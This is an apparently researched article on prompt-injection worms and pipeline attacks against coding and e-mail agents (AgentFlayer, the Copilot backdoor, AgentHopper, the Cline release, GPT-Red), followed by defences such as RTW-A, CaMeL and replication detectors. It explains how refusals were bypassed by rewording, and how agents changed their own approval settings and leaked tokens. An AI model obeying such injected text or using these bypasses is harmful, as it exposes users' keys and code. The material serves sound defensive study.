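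An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once enough owners have repaired the flaws those attacks exploit, but this worm can try other attacks. It uses an openly available language model that fits on a single graphics processor, and it installs further copies of the model on captured machines that have such a processor. Smaller devices send their prompts to those machines. The worm doesn't use any AI company's service, so no AI company can switch it off.

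The team tested the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and IoT (internet-connected) devices, all with known kinds of weaknesses. In seven days, it gained extensive control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

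Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm found on average. The paper was still under peer review. Every machine in the network had a planted weakness, so the result is weak evidence of how far the worm would get in a well-maintained company. The team also left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

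Morris II and the Toronto worm use language models in opposite ways, though news of an "AI worm" can suggest that the Toronto worm is a larger version of Morris II. In Morris II, the attacker's text misleads the victim's model, while the Toronto worm uses a model that belongs to the attacker and works as he intended. It attacks machines with faulty software or weak passwords, whose owners need not use an AI assistant at all. Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware excludes such an attack because it doesn't exploit a language model in the victim's application.

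The Toronto worm would spread just as fast if assistants were trained to ignore injected instructions, and repairing software flaws would not have kept Gemini from opening the window. An attacker could still combine the two kinds of attack by injecting an instruction that gets an agent to download and start such a worm. Neither experiment tested this. Rehberger's program stayed on one machine, and the researchers started the Toronto worm from a machine they had set up for it.

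## Pipeline traversal through tickets, repositories and packages

An injected instruction can reach an assistant even if its user never reads messages from strangers, because companies routinely pass text from one system to another. Suppose Marta's building firm has a form on its website where customers report problems. Software turns each report into a support ticket and copies tickets about the website into a programmer's task list. When the programmer asks his coding assistant to work on the next task, the assistant reads what a stranger typed into the form.

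In pipeline traversal, the payload doesn't need to include an instruction to copy itself, because the firm's own software delivers it. This can happen even when every system works as intended. The form accepts text from anyone, the ticket software copies the customer's words in full to preserve detail, and the assistant reads the task its user chose. The attack depends on connecting the form to the assistant, which would otherwise read only what colleagues had written. If no assistant read the task, the firm would only have an odd message in its task list.

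Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) attributes such attacks to a combination of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and an agent that can act. In a pipeline, different teams often manage these parts, so each team can check its own system and find nothing wrong.

The text also appears more trustworthy as it moves. A stranger's complaint in the support inbox looks like work that a colleague has approved once it is in the task list. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, note that most companies assume a clear boundary between outsiders who submit tickets and employees who handle them with privileged access. That boundary can break when an employee asks an AI tool to summarise a ticket, because the tool reads the outsider's text with the employee's access.

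Software companies have many such pipelines, and their assistants can often run commands and read passwords. Of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026 that Brodt and colleagues surveyed, seven targeted coding assistants. The table compares three demonstrations with an unknown person's attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Where it was waiting | What read it | What followed |
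|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer (2025) | A customer, in the scenario | Ticket in Jira | Cursor, a code editor | Cursor searched for secret keys |
| Copilot backdoor (2025) | Any GitHub user | Issue (a problem report or request) on GitHub | GitHub Copilot | Copilot ran a script that added a backdoor |
| AgentHopper (2025) | The attacker, then a program on each victim's machine | Code repository | Another developer's coding agent | The agent started the same program |
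| Cline (2026) | An unknown GitHub user | Title of an issue on GitHub | Claude, sorting new issues | Probably theft of a publishing token |

### From a support ticket to a developer's keys

Jira is a widely used system for tracking programming tasks. Developers can connect the code editor Cursor to it and ask Cursor's agent to work on a ticket. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from customer-service systems such as Zendesk, so an outsider could put text into Jira by e-mailing a support address.

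Marina Simakov, the researcher who carried out the attack, first wrote a ticket that openly asked for the secret keys in a project's files, and Cursor refused. When she referred to the keys by an innocent-sounding name instead, Cursor found an access token. It could then send the token to an outside website or post it as a comment on the ticket. If the company copies comments back to Zendesk, the token could reach the customer who wrote the ticket.

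In a second test, Simakov tried to obtain dummy login details for Amazon's cloud service, which she had stored outside the project folder. Cursor refused several times but complied with a ticket that described the file indirectly, in encoded text. The External-File Protection setting was on but did not stop Cursor from reading the file. Simakov had turned off automatic approval as a precaution, so Cursor stopped before sending anything.

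Zenity Labs calls this a "0click" attack, although a developer still has to ask Cursor to work on the ticket. The theft runs unattended only if the developer has let Cursor act without approval, which Zenity Labs says is common because approving every action is exhausting. This is a pipeline attack because the ticket passes from Zendesk to Jira. Such transfers are routine, but Simakov's experiments began with a ticket already in Jira, so they did not test whether the transfer leaves an encoded payload intact.

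Cursor's developers replied within three days that they knew of the problem, and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. A company that uses Jira presumably trusts Jira itself, but that gives it no reason to trust everything Jira contains. If customers' tickets end up there, a company that follows the advice strictly could not connect Cursor to Jira.

The case also shows how hard it is to decide where an attack begins to spread. The survey counts AgentFlayer's ticket as lateral movement but lists ForcedLeak, an attack on an agent made by the business-software company Salesforce, as having none. In ForcedLeak, too, an outsider fills in a web form, the company's software stores the text and an agent reads it later. Only one model reads the payload in each case. The pipeline lets an outsider reach an assistant he could not address directly, but it doesn't multiply the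 payload.

### From a feature request to a backdoor

Open-source projects on GitHub usually let anyone open an issue. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, can assign the issue to Copilot. Copilot then writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change for the maintainer to review. In Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), the attacker opens an issue asking for Spanish and French support in a small web application. The issue also contains instructions that the maintainer cannot see on the page.

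Copilot added the languages. While installing a package it needed, it also ran a script that the attacker had presented as a security measure to keep secret. The researchers had the script insert the backdoor so that the model would have as little to do as possible. Once the maintainer accepts the change and deploys the new version, the attacker can send commands to the server. The researchers showed this on their own machine, with an application they had written for the purpose.

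Copilot was behind a firewall that lets it contact only approved sites. Those sites included a GitHub address where anybody can publish files, so the script got through the firewall. ForcedLeak got past a similar list of approved sites because one of the addresses had expired and was for sale for five dollars.

Orca Security found a related attack on Copilot that didn't require a maintainer to assign it the issue. In GitHub Codespaces, an online workspace for programmers, Copilot processed the issue's text automatically. Hidden instructions in the issue made Copilot reveal the workspace's access token, which the researchers used to take over the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft patched the flaw, named RoguePilot, after Orca disclosed it.

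### A payload that travels by Git

AgentHopper adds copying to a pipeline. Developers use Git to send changes to a shared repository and fetch their colleagues' changes, so a payload in one developer's file normally reaches everyone else on the project. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes how Johann Rehberger used this in August 2025.

A coding agent reads the payload in a file, downloads a program and runs it. The program looks for other repositories on the machine, writes the payload into their files and sends the changed files to GitHub. Another developer then fetches one of these repositories. When their agent works with the code, it reads the payload and runs the same program on their machine.

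Each agent has to obey the payload once. An ordinary program, not the agent, copies it, so c, the chance that a copy works, is close to 1. This stretches the definition of self-replication, in which the host writes the copy, but the payload still causes its own reproduction. A cleaned machine can be reinfected through any repository that holds a copy.

Rehberger wanted one payload to work on four agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. He wrote separate instructions for each, with conditions specifying which agent they applied to. heise online's *39C3*, a report from the hacker conference where he presented the work, compares these conditions to "if" statements in ordinary programming. Three of the agents could change their own settings to remove the need for user approval. The fourth, Amazon Q, allowed a search command that could also start other programs.

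All four vendors have fixed these flaws. Rehberger's program asked for his approval before changing each repository, so that it would not escape. The survey describes the attack's outcome as "exponential spread", but Rehberger does not report a growth rate or a number of hops. The attack works only if the developer's machine can send changes without asking for a passphrase and GitHub accepts them without review.

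A payload in a repository can do harm without any of these mechanisms. Agents often read a project's README file for installation instructions. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) provides a collection of real README files with injected instructions for measuring how often different models follow them.

### The unauthorised release of Cline

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), traces the weakness to an automated job that its developers had set up on 21 December 2025, in which Claude read and sorted every new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands.

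The software inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that in every test on a copy of the project, Claude obeyed an instruction in the title to install a package. Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran. Installing the package ran the attacker's code, which Claude had no opportunity to inspect.

The sorting job had no permission to publish Cline or change its source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that built Cline's nightly release. An attacker could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code where the publishing tokens were available. Those tokens worked for publishing the main version of Cline as well as the nightly one.

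Khan had reported the weakness on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which users install the program. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message whose writer claimed to have tokens that still worked. Cline answered on 11 February that it had revoked them all, but somebody used the remaining npm token on 17 February.

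There is good evidence, though not proof, that an injected issue led to this release. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with an injection in its title. The account that opened the issue had copied Cline's repository twelve minutes earlier, and closed the issue about five minutes after opening it. Bargury concludes that the account's owner took the method from Khan's publicly visible test copy. From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache.

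None of these accounts includes a log of Claude obeying that issue or of the token leaving the nightly job. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" have done, and Khan calls the sorting job the most obvious way in. Still, the injected issue, the cache failures, the anonymous message and the use of the token occurred in the expected order, and nobody has proposed another explanation that fits them equally well.

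### How many machines received it

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) counts about 4,000 downloads, which is close to Cline's usual traffic. The program normally has around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, according to a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The number of installations is unknown, and the number of people affected can't be inferred from the downloads because one user or automated build system can download a package many times.

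Opinions differ on how dangerous the release was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with access to passwords and files. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs considers the impact low because installing the package does not start that background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Plate's assessment seems better founded, since Likhith reports no machine on which the service started. Rizwan adds that the rest of the package was identical to the previous version, and that Cline's extensions for code editors, which have far more users, were unaffected.

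In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) called the case the first real hint of an agent worm, though not quite a worm. OpenClaw arrived without injected instructions, so the machines that received it were not hosts. The model sorting Cline's issues was the only one known to have been exposed to the payload. For the attack to become a worm, the newly installed agents would have needed instructions to attack further projects.

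### What the injection contributed

The injection gave strangers a way to run code inside Cline's automated system. Without it, they would have had to get a contribution accepted, use a maintainer's stolen account or exploit some other flaw. Rizwan writes that giving command access to a model while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access.

The rest of the attack relied on conventional mistakes. If the nightly job had not used the shared cache, the intruder would have needed another way to get the publishing tokens, though he might still have stolen the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Separate tokens for the nightly version would have protected the main one. Even after the theft, Cline could have prevented the 17 February release by deleting the right token. A further weakness, according to Plate (2026), was that this long-lived token bypassed the publishing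 process Cline had set up to verify its releases.

The same attacker's other activity also suggests that prompt injection was only one possible way in. According to Bargury, the account targeted a test repository of the software company New Relic a day before the attack on Cline. It hid commands in the name of a branch, a separate line of work in a repository, and the project's software would run them without a language model. Bargury infers that the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating his skill, which would explain why a stolen token that could have caused so much harm was used only to install a legitimate program.

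Cline could have blocked this route by fixing any one of several faults, most of which have well-known remedies. But the injection made the first step unusually easy, because the attacker needed only a free account and one line of text, and no one had to approve anything before Claude read it.

### What happens to a payload on the way

Systems in a pipeline usually change text before passing it on. They convert its format, insert it into templates, shorten it or encode it, and each of these operations can destroy a payload or make it more effective.

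Trail of Bits tried hiding text in several places in a GitHub issue. GitHub removes HTML comments before Copilot receives the text, so a payload hidden there disappears. Other hiding places leave a suspicious blank space on the page. The researchers found one that the maintainer can't see and that survives when the page is converted for Copilot, although the conversion removes part of the surrounding HTML. In Copilot for Word, conversion helps the attacker more directly by turning white text into ordinary text. To know what its assistant reads, a company therefore has to check the text after the last conversion rather than the original page.

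Templates can put injected text in a more authoritative position. Cline's software put an issue's title in the middle of its own instructions to Claude. Copilot's software marked where the issue began and ended, but the payload contained its own markings that imitated a conversation with the user. Copilot could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of markings, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that wording can outweigh a role tag.

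When a model summarises a ticket, it may obey the payload, leave it out or include it in the summary. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of the first possibility. Models received 100 injections found on real web pages, each in several page formats, and people checked whether the models followed the injection instead of summarising the page. The test does not cover a model that resists the injection but includes it in the summary, where a second model may obey it. Summaries usually drop sentences unrelated to the ticket's subject, though attackers can write payloads to survive summarisation.

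A summary can also do harm when it contains no instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that keep information between requests, describes an agent that follows its user's plan exactly but sends a payment to an account number the attacker supplied. Suppose someone posing as a supplier files a ticket asking Marta's firm to pay an invoice to a new account number. A good summary keeps the number, because whoever pays the invoice will need it. A filter that removes every instruction would also leave it in place. The number alone isn't a prompt injection, but it can travel through the same pipeline and do as much damage.

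### What human reviewers can see

A person who checks text at one point in the pipeline may not see what the assistant reads at another. This belongs to a known class of flaws in which software later uses something other than what somebody checked. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack in which the maintainer could not see the injected instructions when assigning an issue to Copilot, even by requesting the raw text from GitHub. Copilot then added a weakness to the project's automated jobs that the attacker could exploit from his own account.

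The maintainer can also catch the attack when reviewing the finished code, so Trail of Bits designed its backdoor to pass that review too. It changed a line in a lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages a program uses and where to download them. Programmers rarely read changes to such files, and even more rarely check each address. The request for new languages was also a good reason for the file to change. Trail of Bits expects the backdoor to pass review but did not test it on reviewers, so Brodt and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the demonstration produced backdoors that pass human review.

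An approval step also protects only the release route that includes it. Cline told Khan that its maintainers had to approve production releases, and it believed this had reduced the exposure. The attacker did not need their approval because his token let him publish directly to npm.

### Instructions in training data

Tickets and public repositories can also supply training data for later models. An attack that uses text in that data to change how a model behaves is called training-data poisoning. It is separate from the pipeline because the model learns a behaviour during training rather than reading an instruction during a task. Brodt and colleagues limit promptware to inputs that manipulate a model while it is in use (at inference time).

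An injected instruction and a poisoned model need different repairs. If Copilot obeys an instruction in an issue, removing the text from its input stops the behaviour in a new session, provided that no copy remains in its memory or files. A model that learned the behaviour from the text in training can repeat it even after the issue is deleted, so the developer has to retrain or replace the model. Replacing the model may not help if the instruction is in a file, because the new model will read the same file.

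People sometimes also use "data poisoning" to mean corrupting documents that a model retrieves, but if the model reads the text when it answers, this is still a prompt injection. If Marta's firm trains an assistant on its old tickets, a malicious ticket among them becomes part of the training data. The same ticket can instruct the assistant that reads it today and influence a model trained on it next year, but the second effect is much less certain because one ticket may have little influence among thousands.

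## Defences and the boundaries they protect

Brodt and colleagues suggest different defences depending on where an attack is spreading. To protect other applications on the same device, they suggest least-privilege tool access, which gives an assistant only the tools it needs for the current step, and component isolation, which puts a layer of software between the model and sensitive data. To protect other people's systems, they suggest self-replication detection, which looks for text that an assistant has copied from its input into its output.

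A security team cannot always choose a defence just from knowing which boundary an attack might cross. ZombieAgent spreads from one user to another, which is the boundary that replication detection is meant to protect. But a detector would find no copied text, because the attacker's server sends the e-mails and ChatGPT never writes out the payload. Restricting where ChatGPT can send data would stop the attack.

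Some of the coding agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied wrote a script to insert their payload into shared files. The agents all worked on one machine, so matching the defence to the boundary would mean narrowing their permissions. But a coding agent has to write files, and a check for copied text would target the spread more directly.

The attack's mechanism is therefore a better guide to choosing a defence than the boundary it crosses. Restricting permissions works against permission abuse, and comparing text works against self-replication, wherever the payload is going. The boundary matters mainly because it limits who can install the defence. For example, Marta's firm can decide what her assistant may do to the office heating, but it can't put a detector in her supplier's mail system.

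### Tags and warnings between agents

An agent that receives a message from another agent may treat it as if a user had written it. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari proposed that the software tag each such message as written by an agent. They reported that the tags significantly reduced the spread of injected instructions when combined with other safeguards.

Tags used alone have two weaknesses. Ye and colleagues found that wording can outweigh a tag. An accurate tag can also be of little help, because a host's message really does come from a fellow agent, and agents that work together have to act on one another's requests.

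Papadopoulos and colleagues instead told agents what to look for by adding a warning to the default SOUL.md file. It said that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea. They generated the warning in a single attempt, without refining it. With the warning in place, none of the four payloads that made agents take actions spread through the chain. In many cases, the agent with the warning persuaded the host to remove the payload from its own SOUL.md.

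The researchers then searched for payloads that could defeat the warning. The model that rewrote the payloads received full transcripts of earlier attempts. After 15 rounds and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond the first new agent, and most had failed to spread even to that one. In rare cases, an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on.

This is unusually good evidence for such a simple defence, because most of the other defences here have not been tested with a search of this kind. However, the search covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four action payloads, and it was small compared with the 4,002 trial runs behind the payload for GPT-5.6 Luna. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not rule out that a jailbreak could get an agent to ignore the warning.

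A disguised payload may be a bigger threat than a jailbreak. The payloads in this search needed open instructions to spread, which are exactly what the warning describes. Warnings did much less against AgentWorm, which disguises its payload as a routine change of settings. An agent might also not recognise that an order to quote an e-mail in full, as in OpenAI's training-session example, is a request to spread anything.

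An operator should put the warning in instructions that the agent cannot change. An agent can edit its own SOUL.md, and in the imitation of Moltbook an installation script replaced the whole file. A script like that would delete any warning stored there. The operator should also check that the warning doesn't make agents refuse ordinary teamwork, such as a coordinator's request to install an update and tell the others to do the same.

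### Controlling when an agent may read and write

Removing only an agent's permission to write files, or only its permission to send messages, partly stopped the worm that Zha and Wang built. Removing both permissions stopped it completely, but the agent could no longer do its normal work.

Their own defence, RTW-A, leaves agents with both permissions but controls the order in which they use them. For each file, the software keeps track of two kinds of event. An exposed read, R, puts the file's text into the model's input, and a tainted write, W, adds text that an attacker may have influenced. The sequence of events must have the form

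R\* W\*

where the asterisk means "any number of times, including none". The agent may read the file as often as it likes until a tainted write occurs, but not afterwards. The sequence R, R, W is allowed, while R, W, R is not.

Suppose Marta's agent reads its task list in the morning and later adds a task because of a stranger's message. The software then does not load the list at the next scheduled check. An ordinary program can still examine the file and report that it is valid or contains an error, because such a report is too short to contain an injected instruction.

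This rule can't cover the stranger's message, which the agent has to read at least once. RTW-A therefore treats the model as contaminated once it reads untrusted text. A contaminated model may not take high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents, running commands or changing its memory. Everything it writes also counts as tainted. Only a process outside the model can lift these restrictions, since a misled model might declare its own output safe.

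Two further rules protect files that have special authority. The software blocks changes to the agent's main configuration files while the agent is running. It also accepts new long-term memories only in a fixed format, not as free text, so a payload can't enter memory as part of a summary.

Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no payload can complete the cycle of being written, read again and acted on. If the payload returns from a file, the software blocks the read, and if it arrives in a new message, the software blocks the risky action that would spread it. The proof assumes that the software detects every exposed read and labels every tainted output. The tested framework had 11 files or other stores that could carry a payload into the model's input, and overlooking any of them would break the guarantee.

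In the researchers' tests, RTW-A blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of their three frameworks. They report that agents continued to do legitimate work, but give no measurements of tasks lost or time added. The disruption could be large, because their list of high-risk actions includes sending messages to outside systems. Under a strict reading, Marta's assistant could not answer a supplier after reading his e-mail. The researchers write that agents could still send messages in authorised operations, so the defence's usefulness depends on who authorises a reply and how often.

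### Permissions, confirmations and fixed plans

An attack on another application or a device usually sends it only a command. The software around the model can check that command without judging whether any text is malicious.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant for tomorrow's meetings. With per-task permissions, the assistant can access only her calendar, so a malicious invitation can't make it start a video call. If she then writes "thanks", the software grants it no tools. This would also stop the delayed instruction that waited for a message like that before making Gemini open a window.

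For this to work, the software has to choose the tools using only Marta's own words. If a model chooses them after reading the whole conversation, the payload can influence the choice. But a reply such as "yes, do the second one" makes sense only with the rest of the conversation, so a strict system will sometimes withhold a tool she needs. A broad request can lead the system to grant too much access. Before Comet emptied a user's Google Drive, the user had asked it to complete any organising tasks in the mail, and a system that took this literally might have granted access to the drive.

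Brodt and colleagues rate least-privilege access and component isolation by expert judgement rather than measurement. They judge that least-privilege access takes a lot of effort to install, because developers must change the agent's architecture, and that it somewhat reduces flexibility. They consider component isolation easier to install and hardly noticeable to users, but say developers have to keep revising its rules as the application and the threats change.

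Asking for confirmation leaves the decision to the user, and works best when the action is unrelated to the request. Someone who has just thanked an assistant for a list of meetings will probably refuse when it asks whether to open a window. But someone who has asked it to answer the morning's mail expects to be asked whether to send a reply, and may approve one with injected instructions at the bottom. Confirmation is therefore likely to protect devices better than other users. Each extra question also makes people more likely to approve the next without reading it.

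Plan-then-execute fixes the steps before the model reads any outside text, but it does not fully protect even a single request. Brodt and colleagues point out that injected text may still change the data used in a planned step, such as the account number for a payment.

CaMeL, a defence published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second extracts the values the program needs from untrusted documents but cannot use tools. The software records where each value came from and checks that origin against security rules before every action. For example, a rule may forbid a payment to an account number that appears only in an e-mail.

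In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an unprotected agent. These figures measure usefulness, not the share of attacks blocked. CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't cause an action the rules forbid, so the guarantee's value depends on the rules.

A fixed plan is least suitable when the user wants the assistant to act on what it finds. If Marta asks it to do whatever the site manager's e-mail says, the steps are in the e-mail, and the software can't plan them in advance without treating the e-mail as instructions.

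### Comparing what an assistant reads with what it writes

A defence at the boundary between two users' e-mail assistants has to check the text of a message or its sender. An assistant could store mail only from known senders, a defence considered in the Morris II paper. This makes it harder for a stranger's payload to enter the first mailbox. But the next copy comes from a colleague, who is a known sender, so the rule does much less to stop the payload from spreading inside a company. The rule also leaves the assistant with less background for its replies.

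The team's own solution was a detector named Virtual Donkey. A self-copying payload appears in both the model's input and its output, so the detector compares each draft the model writes with every e-mail in its input, using three standard measures of similarity. BLEU counts short sequences of words that both texts contain, METEOR also accepts partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. A small statistical classifier then uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user.

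The detector doesn't need to call a language model again, so it adds little cost or delay. The team trained and tested it on 10,000 drafts based on the mail of 100 Enron employees. Half the drafts came from inputs that contained the payload. On the 30% of drafts kept for testing, the detector flagged every draft with the payload and 1.5% of ordinary drafts.

These rates are based on about 1,500 drafts of each kind. A detector that catches all 1,500 payloads could still miss up to 0.2% in the long run, even if every future payload resembles the one tested. The false-positive rate also depends on a threshold adjusted so that the detector missed nothing. At the standard threshold, the detector still caught every payload but flagged 2.8% of ordinary drafts. Surprisingly, METEOR alone did slightly better than all three measures combined, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% at the adjusted threshold.

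### False alarms per million messages

At a rate of 0.015, a million ordinary messages produce

1,000,000 × 0.015 = 15,000 false alarms

In a company of 1,000 people whose assistants each draft 40 messages a day, this means 600 false alarms a day, or about one per person every two days. Whether people keep taking the alarms seriously depends on how many are real, which depends on how common payloads are. The figures in the table are for a detector that catches every payload.

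| Messages with a payload, per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 0.007% |
| 100 | 100 | 14,999 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,850 | 40% |

No confirmed outbreak has occurred, so a company today would be at or below the top row. Its employees would learn to ignore the alarm and might approve the first real payload out of habit. Blocking suspicious messages automatically would avoid this but would also stop 15,000 legitimate messages per million. *Cooperative Automated Worm Response and Detection Immune Algorithm* (2010), a paper on conventional computer worms, warns that cutting a connection because of a false alarm can do as much damage as the worm.

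The Morris II team considers it critical to catch every copy. That makes sense if a single leaked message would be a disaster, but an outbreak can be ended by catching far fewer. In the earlier example of a shared template, the reproduction number was 1.8, so stopping slightly more than 44% of copies would bring it below 1. A company could therefore set a higher detection threshold and accept some misses to get fewer false alarms. It could lower the threshold after finding a payload, when it had reason to expect more.

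### Why quoting and forwarding look like replication

When Marta asks her assistant to forward a supplier's message to Tomas, nearly all of the output matches the input. The same happens when a reply quotes the original in full or a report reproduces a contract clause word for word. The detector measures how much text the assistant copied but not who asked it to, so these harmless messages look like self-replication.

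The ordinary drafts in the test were replies the model wrote, so they probably contained fewer long quotations than real office mail. A company whose assistants often forward messages could expect more than 15,000 false alarms per million. Ignoring quoted passages would reduce the number, but a payload could then travel inside a quotation, as it did in the simulated e-mail about the training session. The mail program may also add the original message below the reply after the detector has checked the model's draft. The payload would then reach the next person even though the model copied nothing.

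Tests on other data suggest that the kind of mail affects the detector's accuracy more than the kind of attack does. The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen draft with a payload higher than a randomly chosen ordinary draft. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 to 1.0 for payloads with three other harmful tasks and 0.96 to 1.0 for payloads with 20 other jailbreaks. With the original payload but e-mails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, it was 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the measures used. The team calls these results high, but a company would still have to test the detector on its own mail before relying on the 1.5% figure.

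The team did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. Such an attacker could try a payload that each host rewords or translates, or have hosts pass on only a link to the payload, as in some of the AgentWorm trials. A link is a few characters in a long message, so it hardly changes the similarity score.

### Labels and checks in pipelines

When a company's software copies a complaint from a web form to a programmer's task list, the copying doesn't indicate an attack, because that is the software's job. But the programmer's assistant receives the text with no indication that a stranger wrote it. A provenance label records where the text came from, so the assistant's software can withhold risky tools while the model reads anything from outside the company.

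Zha and Wang propose strict rules for such labels. Files from a signed, trusted original start as clean, while downloads, files from users and files synchronised from other systems start as untrusted. Any text that a contaminated model writes inherits the untrusted label, even a summary that shares no sentence with its source.

These rules work only where software enforces them, and a pipeline crosses several systems. A label is normally stored in a separate field from the text, so it is lost if the connection between the support system and the task list copies only a ticket's title and description. It is also lost when an employee pastes a sentence into a chat. Git records who saved a change, but not that the wording came from a customer's complaint.

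The receiving system can protect itself by treating all unlabelled text as untrusted. But most text in an office has passed through another system, so assistants would be without their more useful tools for much of the day. To avoid this, the companies that make the two systems have to agree on a common label, and the receiver has to rely on the sender to apply it correctly. Software outside the model must attach the label, because a misled model could mark its own output as clean.

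Brodt and colleagues also suggest cleaning stored text before it enters a database or before it reaches the model. This filtering barely affects users, but developers have to keep updating the filters as attackers find new ways to encode payloads. Another option is to keep vetted instructions in a separate index. When Marta's assistant looks up how the firm approves payments, it would then search only vetted documents, not old tickets that discuss payments.

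The last chance to stop an attack on a software project comes before the project publishes its code. In the Cline case, a rule allowing only the project's verified release process to publish would have blocked the 17 February release. It would not have caught a tampered file that the official build had loaded from the shared cache, because the record would have correctly shown that the official process built the package. Protecting that process requires keeping any job that reads strangers' text away from the files and keys used for releases.

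Simple automated comparisons can help where human reviewers lose patience, and they do not depend on recognising a prompt injection. A program comparing the unauthorised Cline release with the previous version would have listed very few differences. Trail of Bits hid its backdoor in a lock file, where a program can check every download address against a list of approved sources. That check fails if the list includes a site where anyone can publish.

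### Training the model to resist

The defences above each protect particular routes, but training a model to ignore injected instructions helps on every route, as long as the receiving assistant uses that model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company used an automated attacker for this training.

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models. In each simulated task, GPT-Red controlled one part of what the defender read, such as the body of an e-mail, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earned a reward when its injection worked, and the defender earned one when it resisted the injection and completed the user's task, so it could not succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

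GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An attack that inserts false entries into a model's reasoning notes succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

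The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections, whereas spread between users depends on indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed up to 3% of the time on the indirect tests in browsing and developer tools described earlier. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

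Even so, the improvement could greatly reduce spread. In the template example, the outbreak dies out if fewer than 5.6% of assistants obey the payload. A model that failed 3% of the time would be below that limit, though a test score for ordinary injections may not predict how often the model obeys one designed to copy itself. An attacker would also choose the payload that works best rather than an average one. The limit is lower for a document with more readers. If 100 colleagues used the template, the outbreak would die out only if fewer than about 2.2% of assistants obeyed.

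Training also protects some organisations better than others. Marta's supplier may use an older or cheaper model, and her firm has no say in the choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that protection can vary considerably even among models of similar ability.

### Attackers who adapt

Published defences generally work well against the attacks their developers tested, but often much worse against attackers who study the defences. Rewording alone got AgentWorm past Hermes Agent's rules and Måløy's payload past both of Microsoft's fixes. The warning paragraph is so far an exception to this pattern.

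Filters, warnings, replication detectors and trained models all depend on judging text, and an attacker can keep changing the text until the judgement fails. Using several models to check one another adds limited protection because, as Brodt and colleagues note, they may all fail on the same input.

Permissions, fixed plans and rules about reading and writing do not depend on recognising an attack. If an assistant has no access to the heating, an injected instruction cannot give it access, however it is worded. Attackers therefore look for a harmful action that the rules allow, as Trail of Bits did with the list of sites that Copilot's firewall approves. Removing the address that Trail of Bits used from the list would stop every payload that relied on it, whereas an attacker can get around a block on one payload by writing another.

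An organisation therefore has good reason to start by limiting what assistants can do, and to use text-based defences to reduce how often those limits are needed. But the limits reduce an assistant's usefulness more than text-based defences do, and they work worst for e-mail, where the assistant's whole task is to read strangers' text and write to other people. Text-based defences matter most there, although they are easiest to evade.

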